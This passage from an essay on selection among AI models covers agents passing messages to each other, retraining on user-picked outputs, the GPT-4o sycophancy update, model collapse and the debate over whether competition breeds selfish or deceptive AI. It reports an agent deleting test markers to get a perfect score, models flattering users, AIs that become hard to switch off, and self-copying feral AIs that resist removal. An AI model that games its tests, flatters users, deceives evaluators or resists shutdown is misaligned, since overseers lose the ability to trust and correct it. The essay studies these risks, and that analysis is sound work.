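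But the score cannot explain the whole difference. The team built a local copy of Moltbook and ran the same kind of search there with the same two models. A carrier now had to publish a post, and a new agent had to notice it among other posts and adopt its message. The search found posts that infected their first reader, but none that went on to infect a second, even when the agents had empty persona files and the message was harmless. The agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and their reposts blended the message with the philosophical talk around it. The only success, a modest one, came when an ordinary program did the copying instead of the agent.

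The local copy was small, with background posts from only six agents, and some carriers may not have posted because they recognized the same names. Still, the search worked in the chain but not in the feed. In the chain, each message went privately to an agent that had little else to do, and an exact copy could be kept in a file for the next exchange. In the 20-hop experiment, those conditions may have been enough for some improvement without anyone ranking the variants. Agents that work inside one company, message one another directly and keep files between sessions are closer to those conditions than Moltbook's agents were, although the company could also give them all the warning.

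## Selected outputs that return as training data

Selection changes weights when a developer trains a new model on text or images that people picked from an earlier model's output, whereas passing a message from agent to agent changes no model's weights. Gradient descent trains the new model to reproduce what the picked examples have in common, and the model can then show those traits in situations where nobody picked between outputs. The persona enthusiasts who wrote manifestos for future training data were trying to influence later models this way.

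The image generator Midjourney is a simple example. It offers four pictures for each request, and the user asks for a larger version of the favorite. Researchers gathered these enlarged pictures into a dataset, JourneyDB, on which others can train models. Together, the users influenced what a later model would produce, but their part of the process was undirected because each of them only wanted a good picture.

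### Choices that act as a reward

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if a developer repeats this cycle. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces output x, and let r(x) be a score for how much users like it. A user sees K outputs and picks x with probability

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over the K outputs)

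If one output scores one unit higher than another, users who see only those two pick it 73 percent of the time.

The next model trains only on the picked outputs. Output x could have appeared in any of the K positions, so its expected share of the picks is K × p(x) times its chance of winning when it appears. With many options per choice, the sum in the formula comes close to K times A, where A is the average of e^r over everything the model produces. The two K's cancel. If the new model reproduces the picked outputs in the right proportions, then

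p′(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / A

This is the replicator equation with e^r as the fitness. The next round multiplies by e^r again and divides by a new average, which again cancels out of the ratio between any two outputs. After T rounds, p_T(x) is therefore proportional to

p_0(x) × e^(T × r(x))

Suppose 1 percent of a model's outputs are of a type that scores one unit above the rest, so the odds of that type start at 1 to 99. Five rounds of selection multiply the odds by e^5, or about 148. The odds are then about 148 to 99, and the type accounts for about 60 percent of outputs.

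The earlier formula for reinforcement learning that penalizes drift has the same form, p_0 × e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. T rounds of retraining on picked outputs therefore match reinforcement learning with β = 1/T, and each further round weakens the penalty. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising because imitating picked outputs seems to be a different task from maximizing a reward with such a penalty. In retraining, the developer never measures r and never sees the outputs that users rejected.

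### Fewer options and fresh human data

Two changes make the example more realistic. Users rarely choose among more than a few options, and developers rarely train only on an earlier model's output. If chosen outputs make up a share s of the training data and the rest is fresh human data, the equation becomes

p′(x) = (1 − s) × h(x) + s × p(x) × e^r(x) / A

where h(x) is the frequency of x in the human data. The table follows the same type of output, in percent, assuming that it also makes up 1 percent of the human data.

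| Training data in each round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen outputs only, many options | 2.7 | 60 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Chosen outputs only, four options | 1.9 | 21 | 92 | 100 |
| Half human data, many options | 1.8 | 8 | 17 | 23 |
| Three quarters human data, many options | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Fresh human data has the same effect as copying errors. A rare type spreads on its own only if s × e^r is greater than A, which is close to 1 while most outputs are ordinary. A type that users like this much therefore spreads only if chosen outputs make up more than 37 percent of the data. For a type with a 10 percent advantage, the threshold is 91 percent, the same as for copying fidelity. Below the threshold, a type's share of outputs settles somewhat above its share of the human data, as in the last row.

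With K options, no output can increase its share more than K-fold in a round, however popular it is. That gives a second kind of limit. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the data (less than a quarter for four options), the model's total drift from the human data has a fixed ceiling.

They also tested the theory on a generator of small photographs in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, it made 50,000 images, from which a simulated chooser kept 2,500 to train the next version. When the chooser preferred images that a separate classifier labeled as airplanes, airplanes came to dominate the output. In another test, the chooser preferred images that the classifier could confidently place in any category. The proportions of the categories became steadily more unequal, even though this rule didn't name a favored category, because the classifier is more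 confident about some categories than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly equal, though the classifier's average confidence still rose before leveling off.

### Mixed tastes and imperfect learners

The formula assumes that all users share one fixed set of tastes, and under that assumption variety disappears. In the version with many options, the average of e^r rises each round by its variance divided by A, so it stops rising only when all remaining outputs are equally popular. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that groups with different tastes can prevent this loss of variety under certain conditions. The model then settles on a stable mix of what each group likes, even without fresh human data. Picbreeder's users similarly kept its archive varied because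 they wanted different things.

Some users may also choose bad outputs on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated this with the same kind of small photographs and found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to correct for it.

The most important assumption here is that the new model reproduces the selected outputs exactly. If it did, retraining could only make existing dispositions more common, like any selection without mutation.

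A real network learns features that many examples share and applies them to new requests, rather than storing a list of outputs with their frequencies. It can therefore combine features that never occurred together in the data, so training supplies both inheritance and some new variation. Training can also use many choices at once. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit, so a million ratings carry up to a million bits, whereas all of GEPA's choices in one run came to at most 401 bits. The ratings actually carry far less than that maximum, because most people like much the same things and many clicks are careless. Even so, clicks on answers to different questions can add up to a general change in behavior, which they could not do if people merely copied the answers.

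### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a change in ChatGPT, an update to GPT-4o that the company released over April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate their answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and also named changes to memory and the use of fresher data as possible contributors. It did not publish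 a test that separates the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

The update did well on the standard evaluations before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday the problem was clear from early use. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

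OpenAI and its users each did part of this selection. OpenAI's part was directed, since it decided whether to turn users' ratings into a reward, how much weight to give them, and whether to release the resulting model. The ratings determined which kinds of answer the new reward favored, but no user gave a rating in order to make ChatGPT more sycophantic for everyone else. OpenAI did not want that either, and its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy. The process therefore had a deliberate objective, but an important part of what it selected for came from users' rating habits, which nobody had examined.

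*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. People rate an answer soon after reading it, before they know whether the advice was good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because researchers don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

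GPT-4o could already flatter people, so the episode is an example of steering an existing ability, not building a new one. A single update changed how the model treated users on a wide range of subjects, whereas reposted seeds would have needed many generations to make a persona common. The change was easy to reverse because one company controlled the weights and still had the old version.

### Learners that change their own future inputs

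A model influences the people who use it, and so affects the choices that later train it. Suppose a news site scores a recommender by how well it predicts what readers will click. The recommender could raise its score by predicting better, or by changing the readership until the people who remain are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied an early form of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, testing which training methods lead a learner to raise its score in the second way.

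In their simplest test with rewards, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point on the current turn and raises it by a full point on the next. The researchers set the learner to count only the current turn's reward, so the intended behavior was to defect every time. Learners that used a plain gradient method almost always did so.

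The researchers then added an outer layer of selection. They trained many learners in parallel, and at regular intervals they replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changed the learning rates. Large populations then often learned to cooperate. The scoring rule for each turn had not changed, but learners that had cooperated on the previous turn had higher scores when selection came. Selection favored cooperation even when it came after every turn, because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous turn.

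Selection among whole learners thus favored a benefit that the training inside each learner did not account for. The selection was directed, since the researchers supplied the score, but nobody scored the learners on how they affected their own future. Learners can also come to cooperate without outer selection. In one test without it, three of five learners using Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, settled into cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

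A simulated news recommender gave a similar result. With outer selection, it became accurate sooner, and its readers' interests changed faster and further. The difference appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, so less accurate ones apparently could not exploit the opportunity to change readers' interests. The simulation was built so that reading an article increased interest in its topic, and the experiment measured how much selection increased the resulting drift.

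Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one. This mostly restored the intended behavior in the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends Ferbach's analysis to users whose preferences change along with the model, and tests it with image generators and with GPT-2, an early language model, on news text. It identifies drifting preferences and a loss of variety as risks. Real data again stabilizes the retraining loop, and the paper offers a way to choose that data to bring the loop to a desired state. In this setting the model learns from what people pick, so preferences can drift even if no part of the model is trying to change them.

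### Model collapse

Retraining can also make models worse, a concern that *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made widely known. Each model learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output. If a kind of content appears once in a million outputs and the sample contains a million, there is a 37 percent chance that the sample misses it. Later models then never learn it unless something brings it back. This is the same neutral drift that let usernames become fashionable on the German wikis, and it removes rare variants before selection can act on them.

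A simple case shows how the damage builds up. Suppose you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat. The variance typically halves about every 69 rounds, while the center wanders from where it started. With 10,000 numbers per round, the variance takes nearly 7,000 rounds to halve.

How serious this is for real models depends partly on what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. One research group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. In an early version of Shumailov's experiments, a small language model trained repeatedly on its own text ended with an error measure 12.5 to 50 percent higher than the first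 model's, but did not keep getting worse.

The later models in that experiment also produced some text that the first one would never have written. Shumailov's group counted this as a fault, and it does make the models less accurate. But it also means that retraining creates new variants by mistake, as mutation does, and users could in principle select the few that are better.

Many of the most alarming results come from experiments that discard all old data after each round. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that real developers keep old data and add to it, which avoids the worst outcomes, though they still consider the loss of rare content a real threat. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of human data shrinks toward zero, if the number of samples per round grows slowly with the number of rounds.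 It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse comes quickly even though data accumulates.

Choosing the better outputs removes many errors before the next round of training, but it speeds up the loss of variety when everyone prefers the same ones. A chain of models trained only on its own popular outputs would therefore soon have little variety left to select from. In Hintze's experiment, a child model kept only about a third of its parent's abilities, which is another reason to doubt that such a chain could accumulate skill without outside data.

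### How much AI text reaches the next model

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how much AI text is on the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

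Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI writing on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33 percent for pages only in English. Both used the same main detector, but Pew reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for AI-written pages the detector missed. The true share is therefore quite uncertain. Pew also found AI writing on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, but notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample.

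Much of this text is on pages that few people link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate the AI share at 27.5 percent on the least-linked sites and 11.6 percent on the most-linked ones. If links are a rough sign of what people find worth passing on, readers' choices have not yet made AI text more common on the most-linked sites than elsewhere. But the estimates exclude most social media and all short posts, where people repost the most.

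Developers then filter what they collect, and their filters vary widely. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that three public filtering procedures kept between 0.1 and 50.8 percent of one kind of machine-generated text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that another public procedure kept about 5.5 percent of web pages with reader comments. The leading companies do not publish their filters in enough detail for outsiders to calculate how much AI text they keep.

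Filtering is directed selection, but it can favor features that nobody intended. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, rewrote documents in the style of Wikipedia and found that a widely used quality filter would reverse its decision on about 7 percent of them, accepting text it had rejected. If a model writes in the style such filters favor, more of its text will end up in the training data, whether or not that text is more accurate. Filters may also matter less in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that their benefit shrinks as developers use more computing power, and predicts that the share of AI-generated text in Common Crawl will grow.

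Developers usually remove duplicates as well. A post that a thousand people copied word for word may count only once in training, which would cancel most of the advantage it gained by spreading. A text that people rewrote as they passed it on would keep more of that advantage, but the copies would be less faithful to the original.

If AI text made up 24 percent of a model's training data and users had selected all of it, a rare type of output would need a fitness of more than 1/0.24, or about 4.2, to become more common on its own. Users would have to prefer it to an ordinary output about 81 percent of the time in direct comparisons. The real threshold is higher because most AI text on the web never went through such a selection and comes from many models. User ratings that a company feeds directly into training avoid this dilution, as in the GPT-4o update, but someone at the company must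 first decide to use them.

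## Whether users and markets act as natural selection on AI models

People choose among whole models as well as among single outputs. They subscribe to one chatbot and drop another, or download an open model and adapt it, and companies then build more models like the ones that succeeded. Since 2023, researchers have debated whether this amounts to natural selection and which traits it would favor.

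### The argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the premises that competition among companies and armed forces makes natural selection a major force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The first premise rests on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differential copying, all of which the seed prompts showed. AI models vary, and users adopt some far more than others. Models can inherit traits without being literally copied, because a company that trains a model from scratch still reuses designs, data and methods that worked before. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for rivals such as Chrome, and Microsoft then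 built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

In the second premise, "selfish" describes any behavior that spreads an AI's own features at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught breaking it. The second kind have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy them. Similarly, an AI that a company has built into its daily operations is harder to switch off than one it uses occasionally, so it will tend to last longer. AIs that are hard to switch off could become common this way even if nobody wanted that.

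This definition is so broad that an AI counts as selfish if it takes over someone's job without knowing that people exist. That makes the second premise easier to defend but the conclusion less alarming. Hendrycks's historical evidence has a similar weakness. He points out that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but understand much less of how today's neural networks work. Competition did favor performance over transparency, but developers knew they were making that trade-off, and a system that is hard to understand isn't necessarily selfish.

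Hendrycks deliberately ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection. A manager who must adopt the most profitable model or lose to a competitor has little choice, so Hendrycks counts that decision as natural selection too. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are too weak to predict selfishness. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that places evolving populations on several scales, including how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design cause small changes in fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. AI development is far from the typical biological case, because engineers make large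 planned changes, borrow from unrelated models and decide what to keep.

For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is who controls reproduction. Biologists usually use the same criterion to tell domesticated animals from others. Dogs evolved under Lewontin's conditions just as wolves did, but people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became docile. Other people bred dogs to fight. A domesticated AI could likewise be dangerous if an army bred it to kill, but its traits would depend on what its breeders wanted. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of natural selection to show that it is happening and a narrow one, blind selection, to predict its results.

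That criticism of the argument's logic is fair, but breeders can also produce traits they did not ask for. A company that selects agents only for profit may get agents that break the law. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other technologies safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and partly because governments regulate them. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has more uses than either technology and is harder to understand, which makes it harder to regulate.

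Competition can favor safety when buyers notice the harm and suffer from it themselves. Plane crashes meet both conditions, because they are widely reported and the airline's customers are among the victims. AI harms meet them only sometimes, so an AI that flatters its user or harms strangers may not lose any customers.

### Many breeders or none

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI could be approaching the ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises without human control. In passages that Boudry quotes, they object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and users, hobbyists and competitors favor different things. Selection also continues after release. A company may train its model to be docile, but social media platforms may then favor versions that hold people's attention, and spammers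 versions that get past filters.

Boudry answered that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan, often without realizing they were breeding them. He added that varied tastes should make it less likely that all AIs become the same type, just as dog breeders produced many kinds of dogs. A model that a spammer has selected to evade filters may do harm, but it serves the spammer's purpose.

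The farmers' selection was undirected, like that of the readers who reposted seeds. Darwin called such cases "unconscious selection" and used them to connect deliberate breeding with natural selection. Calling the farmers breeders therefore does not tell us which traits will spread. The Price equation is more useful here because, under it, selection favors a trait that correlates with leaving more copies, whoever does the choosing.

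By that test, Boudry is right about traits on which tastes differ. If half of all users prefer blunt models and the other half avoid them equally strongly, bluntness has no advantage on average. But a trait that nearly everyone rewards can spread even if nobody wants it to become common. Flattery seems to be such a trait, judging by the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Resistance to being switched off is less likely to spread this way, since most owners want to be able to stop a program. The exception is a system that becomes hard to remove only after its owner depends on it.

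OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update because it alone controlled the weights. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Open models already make such control impossible. These models are not feral, however, because people still decide to run them and pay for the computers. AI agents have copied themselves in tests, but to form a feral population, the copies would also have to vary and keep themselves running without an owner.

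### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues also object that AI developers select for intelligence, which might affect whether people can control AI systems, while farmers bred animals for traits that do not affect control, such as fur color or the taste of milk. Boudry replies that chess programs now far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than before. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only make chess moves and gains nothing by influencing people.

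In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a shortened version of Boudry's argument, along with a reply. Müller and colleagues replied that people will only be able to test complex AIs "phenotypically", by watching what they do, and so could miss rare catastrophic failures. The spiral personas appeared in roughly one in 1.6 million chats, so almost any such test would have missed them.

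Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. Their experience is only partly reassuring, because new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous, as Boudry and Friederich themselves mention. Breeders could learn from such mistakes because each one did limited harm.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They think deceptive AIs could gain power over people and eventually the means to reproduce. Boudry argues that what looks like deception in a language model is mostly imitation of human writing. In nature, a deceiver's genes spread if the deception works, whereas a deployed model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

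That last claim is too strong. If a company trains its next model on users' ratings, and users rate misleading answers highly because they are pleasing, the next model can give more of them. Boudry also points out that companies retrain models that they catch deceiving people, so selection can work against deception too. The outcome depends on how often they catch it. To use invented numbers, suppose that undetected deception wins a model 10 percent more users, and that the company scraps any model it catches deceiving people. Deception then spreads only if the company catches it less than about 9 percent of the time.

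Müller and colleagues also argue that the possible harm is so great that governments should act before the risk is certain. Boudry replies that this kind of precaution ignores what people lose by giving up a technology, as when countries rejected nuclear power and burned more fossil fuel. But he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves, so they disagree mainly about how close the danger is. Even Müller and colleagues write that evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps".

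### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. Domesticated animals have done so, although *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the biology, notes that domestication can leave them less able to thrive in the wild. Boudry expects feral AIs to resemble computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a truly catastrophic outcome.

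Computer viruses are a good precedent for some parts of the problem. They exploit weaknesses in computers and copy themselves without the permission of the computers' owners, and defenders have to find them. A large model should be easier to find than a virus because it needs far more storage and computing power. But malware can spread long before most defenders can react. Within ten minutes, the Slammer worm of 2003 had reached about 90 percent of the computers it could infect.

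Computer viruses are a poor precedent for evolution. Boudry and Friederich list most of them as a marginal case of natural selection because they copy themselves without inheriting new variations. Some change their code, but usually only to evade scanners, and it is human programmers who improve what they do. Decades of experience therefore show that defenders can usually keep up with human programmers, but that is little evidence of whether they could keep up with malware that improves by itself.

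Müller and colleagues worry that attempts to remove feral AIs would select for the ones that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This depends on how thorough the removal is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that defenders delete 99 percent of ordinary copies in each generation but only 90 percent of a resistant variant's. Resistant copies are then ten times as likely to survive, so the variant grows from one in a million to half the population in six generations.

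The resistant variant can still die out. If each survivor makes five copies before the next round of deletions, an ordinary agent leaves an average of 0.05 survivors and a resistant one leaves 0.5, so both populations shrink. If each survivor makes 20 copies, a resistant agent leaves an average of two survivors, and the resistant population grows. Imperfect control is dangerous mainly if some variant can still replace its losses. Defenders need to act on that variant before it improves further.

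### Family trees of open models

Most of this debate relies on analogies, but researchers can study the family trees of open models. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share them. They linked each adapted model to the one it came from where records allowed, and compared the descriptions and other data that developers had posted.

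Models from the same family resembled one another more than unrelated models did, so there was heredity. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Slow, random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Siblings are more alike than parent and child only if most children change in the same direction. Suppose a trait has two possible values, and each child switches from the parent's value with probability m. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m, and two children match each other with probability (1 − m)² + m². These probabilities are 90 and 82 percent if m is 10 percent, but 30 and 58 percent if m is 70 percent.

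The study found that licenses tended to become more permissive, often in violation of the original model's terms. Multilingual models tended to become English-only, and model descriptions became shorter and relied more on templates. None of these changes gives a model a new ability or makes it harder to control.

These are also changes between parent and child, which the Price equation puts in its second term, separate from selection. They do not show that models with permissive licenses leave more descendants than others. Some models did leave far more descendants than others, but a well-known company's model can attract developers for reasons unrelated to its quality. Measuring selection would require comparing similar models and checking which traits predict how many descendants they leave.

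Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agent systems record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and deployment settings. They intend the records for audits, but combining the records with counts of copies would also make this comparison possible.

A merged model has more than one parent, and developers also borrow data and methods from unrelated models. Boudry and Friederich argue that so much borrowing weakens natural selection by tangling the lines of descent. Bacteria are a counterexample, because genes for antibiotic resistance move between unrelated bacteria and selection still spreads them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a similar possibility in the paper by Müller and colleagues, in which a language model works out what it needs to survive and then finds code that provides it. Borrowing may make it harder for selection to favor one whole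 model over another but easier for a useful component to spread.

### When AIs design their successors

Two mathematical papers from 2026 study what happens if AI systems design the next generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents possible programs as an infinite branching tree. Each program proposes new programs with certain probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its descendants. The model leaves out communication between AIs and any ability of the AIs to adjust their designs to how people behave.

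In this model, a program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants produce successful descendants of their own. Suppose one program triples its numbers in the first generation but its descendants only replace themselves, while another program and all its descendants double theirs. After two generations, the second line leads by four to three. Average fitness need not rise, because every program might produce successors worse than itself.

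Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that only makes exact copies of itself. Locking protects improvements from bad redesigns. But locked copies also take over almost the whole population, much as networks that had stopped mutating took over in some of Hintze's experiments. The proof doesn't limit how many generations average fitness could take to get close to the highest level.

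If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection in Harris's model favors both deception and ability. This is a problem for the domestication argument, because deception spreads even though humans fully control reproduction. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. That would help only with abilities that such tests can measure.

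Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, do calculate speeds. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and in each generation the environment rewards only one of them. Individuals that chose it leave offspring, and the rest leave none. A group grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing an action equals the probability p that the environment rewards it. If the share is f instead, the group's growth falls short by

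p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

per generation. In the main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. The old behavior then costs 0.081, or about 8 percent of growth per generation.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways to adapt. In Darwinian evolution, behavior never changes within a group, so the population adapts only as the better-adapted group takes over. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned, which each generation closes 10 percent of the remaining distance to the best behavior. In agent-directed evolution, an agent first tries several variants, each of which closes a random share of the distance, up to half. It keeps the best one and then learns as before. The table gives the average number of generations needed to reduce the loss to a given percentage of its starting value.

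| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the better-adapted group starts so rare. For the loss to fall to 1 percent of its starting value, that group has to grow from one in 10,000 to about 90 percent of the population, which multiplies its odds by about 90,000. At 8 percent per generation, this takes about 140 generations. Learning is faster because everyone improves at once. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the best behavior, so the distance has to shrink to a tenth. Closing 10 percent of the remaining distance each generation takes 22 generations.

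The large differences in speed depend on the assumption that learning and search always move in the right direction. Language models revising prompts are much less reliable, and in Hu and Tang's experiments most rewrites after the first did not help. Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation, so in their model Darwinian evolution could never begin if nobody had the better behavior at the start.

When the agents are then given an evaluator with the wrong target, they approach that target just as quickly as they would the right one, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. This can happen in practice, as when one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that a test used to detect invented tool use.

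In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the group whose behavior leaves the most offspring keeps growing relative to the others. But the correction is slow if the wrong target is close to the right one. If the value that leaves the most offspring is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.5, the better group has an advantage of only about 2 percent per generation and takes about 460 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. In a market, the same correction would help people only to the extent that AI models spread by serving them well.

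## How far ecosystem-scale selection could get in ten years

Biologists have argued since the 1950s about how fast selection can gather information. Their results, together with the speed of copying online and the amount of information in trained models, allow a rough estimate of what undirected selection among deployed outputs could do in ten years.

### Speed limits on selection

In 1957 Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for one useful gene to replace its rival. Suppose that carriers of the old gene die slightly more often, by a fraction s, and that a share p of a population of N already has the new gene. In each generation, s(1 − p)N deaths then help the new gene to spread. Since p grows at a rate of s × p × (1 − p), these deaths add up over the whole takeover to

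N × ln(1/p₀)

where p₀ is the starting share. The advantage s has canceled out, so a small advantage costs as many deaths as a large one and merely takes longer.

*Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) reviews how Haldane and later critics estimated this cost. Haldane put it at 20 to 30 times the population for a typical gene and assumed that at most about 10 percent of deaths could contribute, which allowed one replacement every 300 generations. Warren Ewens objected that this compared the population with an ideal individual carrying every useful gene, who probably did not exist. Using the best individual likely to exist reduced the 300 generations to about 20. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein instead asked how many spare offspring a species has. If each adult produces k offspring on which selection can act, and a gene starts at frequency p₀, one replacement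 can happen every ln(1/p₀)/ln(k) generations. For a k of 1.1 and a starting frequency of one in 10,000, that is 97 generations. Matheson and colleagues then checked the 10 percent assumption against survival data for 517 varieties of thale cress in eight environments, and found that a much higher proportion of deaths contributed to adaptation in every environment.

Texts produce even more surplus copies than weeds produce surplus offspring. If a popular prompt can leave 1,000 copies before the next round of reposting, the Nei and Felsenstein formula gives 1.3 generations. Selection among texts is slower than this because most copies disappear for reasons unrelated to their quality.

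The geneticist Motoo Kimura expressed the limit in bits in 1961. Spreading a gene from a fraction p₀ of the population to all of it supplies log2(1/p₀) bits, and Kimura concluded that a population able to double each generation gains at most about 1 bit per generation. The limit is higher when parents have more offspring. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive to reproduce, which supplies 3 bits.

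Mixing genes from two parents can exceed Kimura's limit. *Why have sex?* (MacKay, 2002) models a genome with G positions, each either good or bad, where the better half of the children survive. With mutation alone, the population gained about 1 bit per generation, because most changes to a decent genome do harm. Mixing two parents' genes produces children who differ widely but are on average as good as their parents. Both this spread and the gain per generation grow with the square root of G. With 1,000 positions, a population that mixed its genes became nearly perfect in about 80 generations, while MacKay's theory gives about 2,000 for mutation alone.

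That result assumes that each position contributes independently. When MacKay made positions work in pairs, mixing was a disadvantage at first because it split up working pairs. Mixing also broke up the more complex loops in DarwinTunes.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers both cases. Let x be a variant's share of the population and w its fitness divided by the average. They define the cost of selection, C, as the sum of x × w × log2(w) over all variants. If the better half of a population has two offspring each and the rest have none, C is 1 bit. The information gained in a generation is then at most

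N × C

or twice that if selection chooses two parents for each child. Information here means how far selection has shifted the odds of different outcomes from what chance alone would produce.

With a million individuals, this limit is a million times higher than Kimura's. But a population approaches it only if selection acts weakly on many small differences at once. If selection is so strong that one variant takes over in a single generation, the gain falls to 1 bit per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection could in principle have specified a tenth of the human genome, about 600 million bits, in a million generations. They consider it unlikely to have happened that fast, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

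### Which designs selection can learn

Selection can fail to reach a design, however many bits of information it gathers, if none of the steps toward that design scores better than the alternatives. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) proposed a theory of which mechanisms can evolve with realistic population sizes and in realistic amounts of time.

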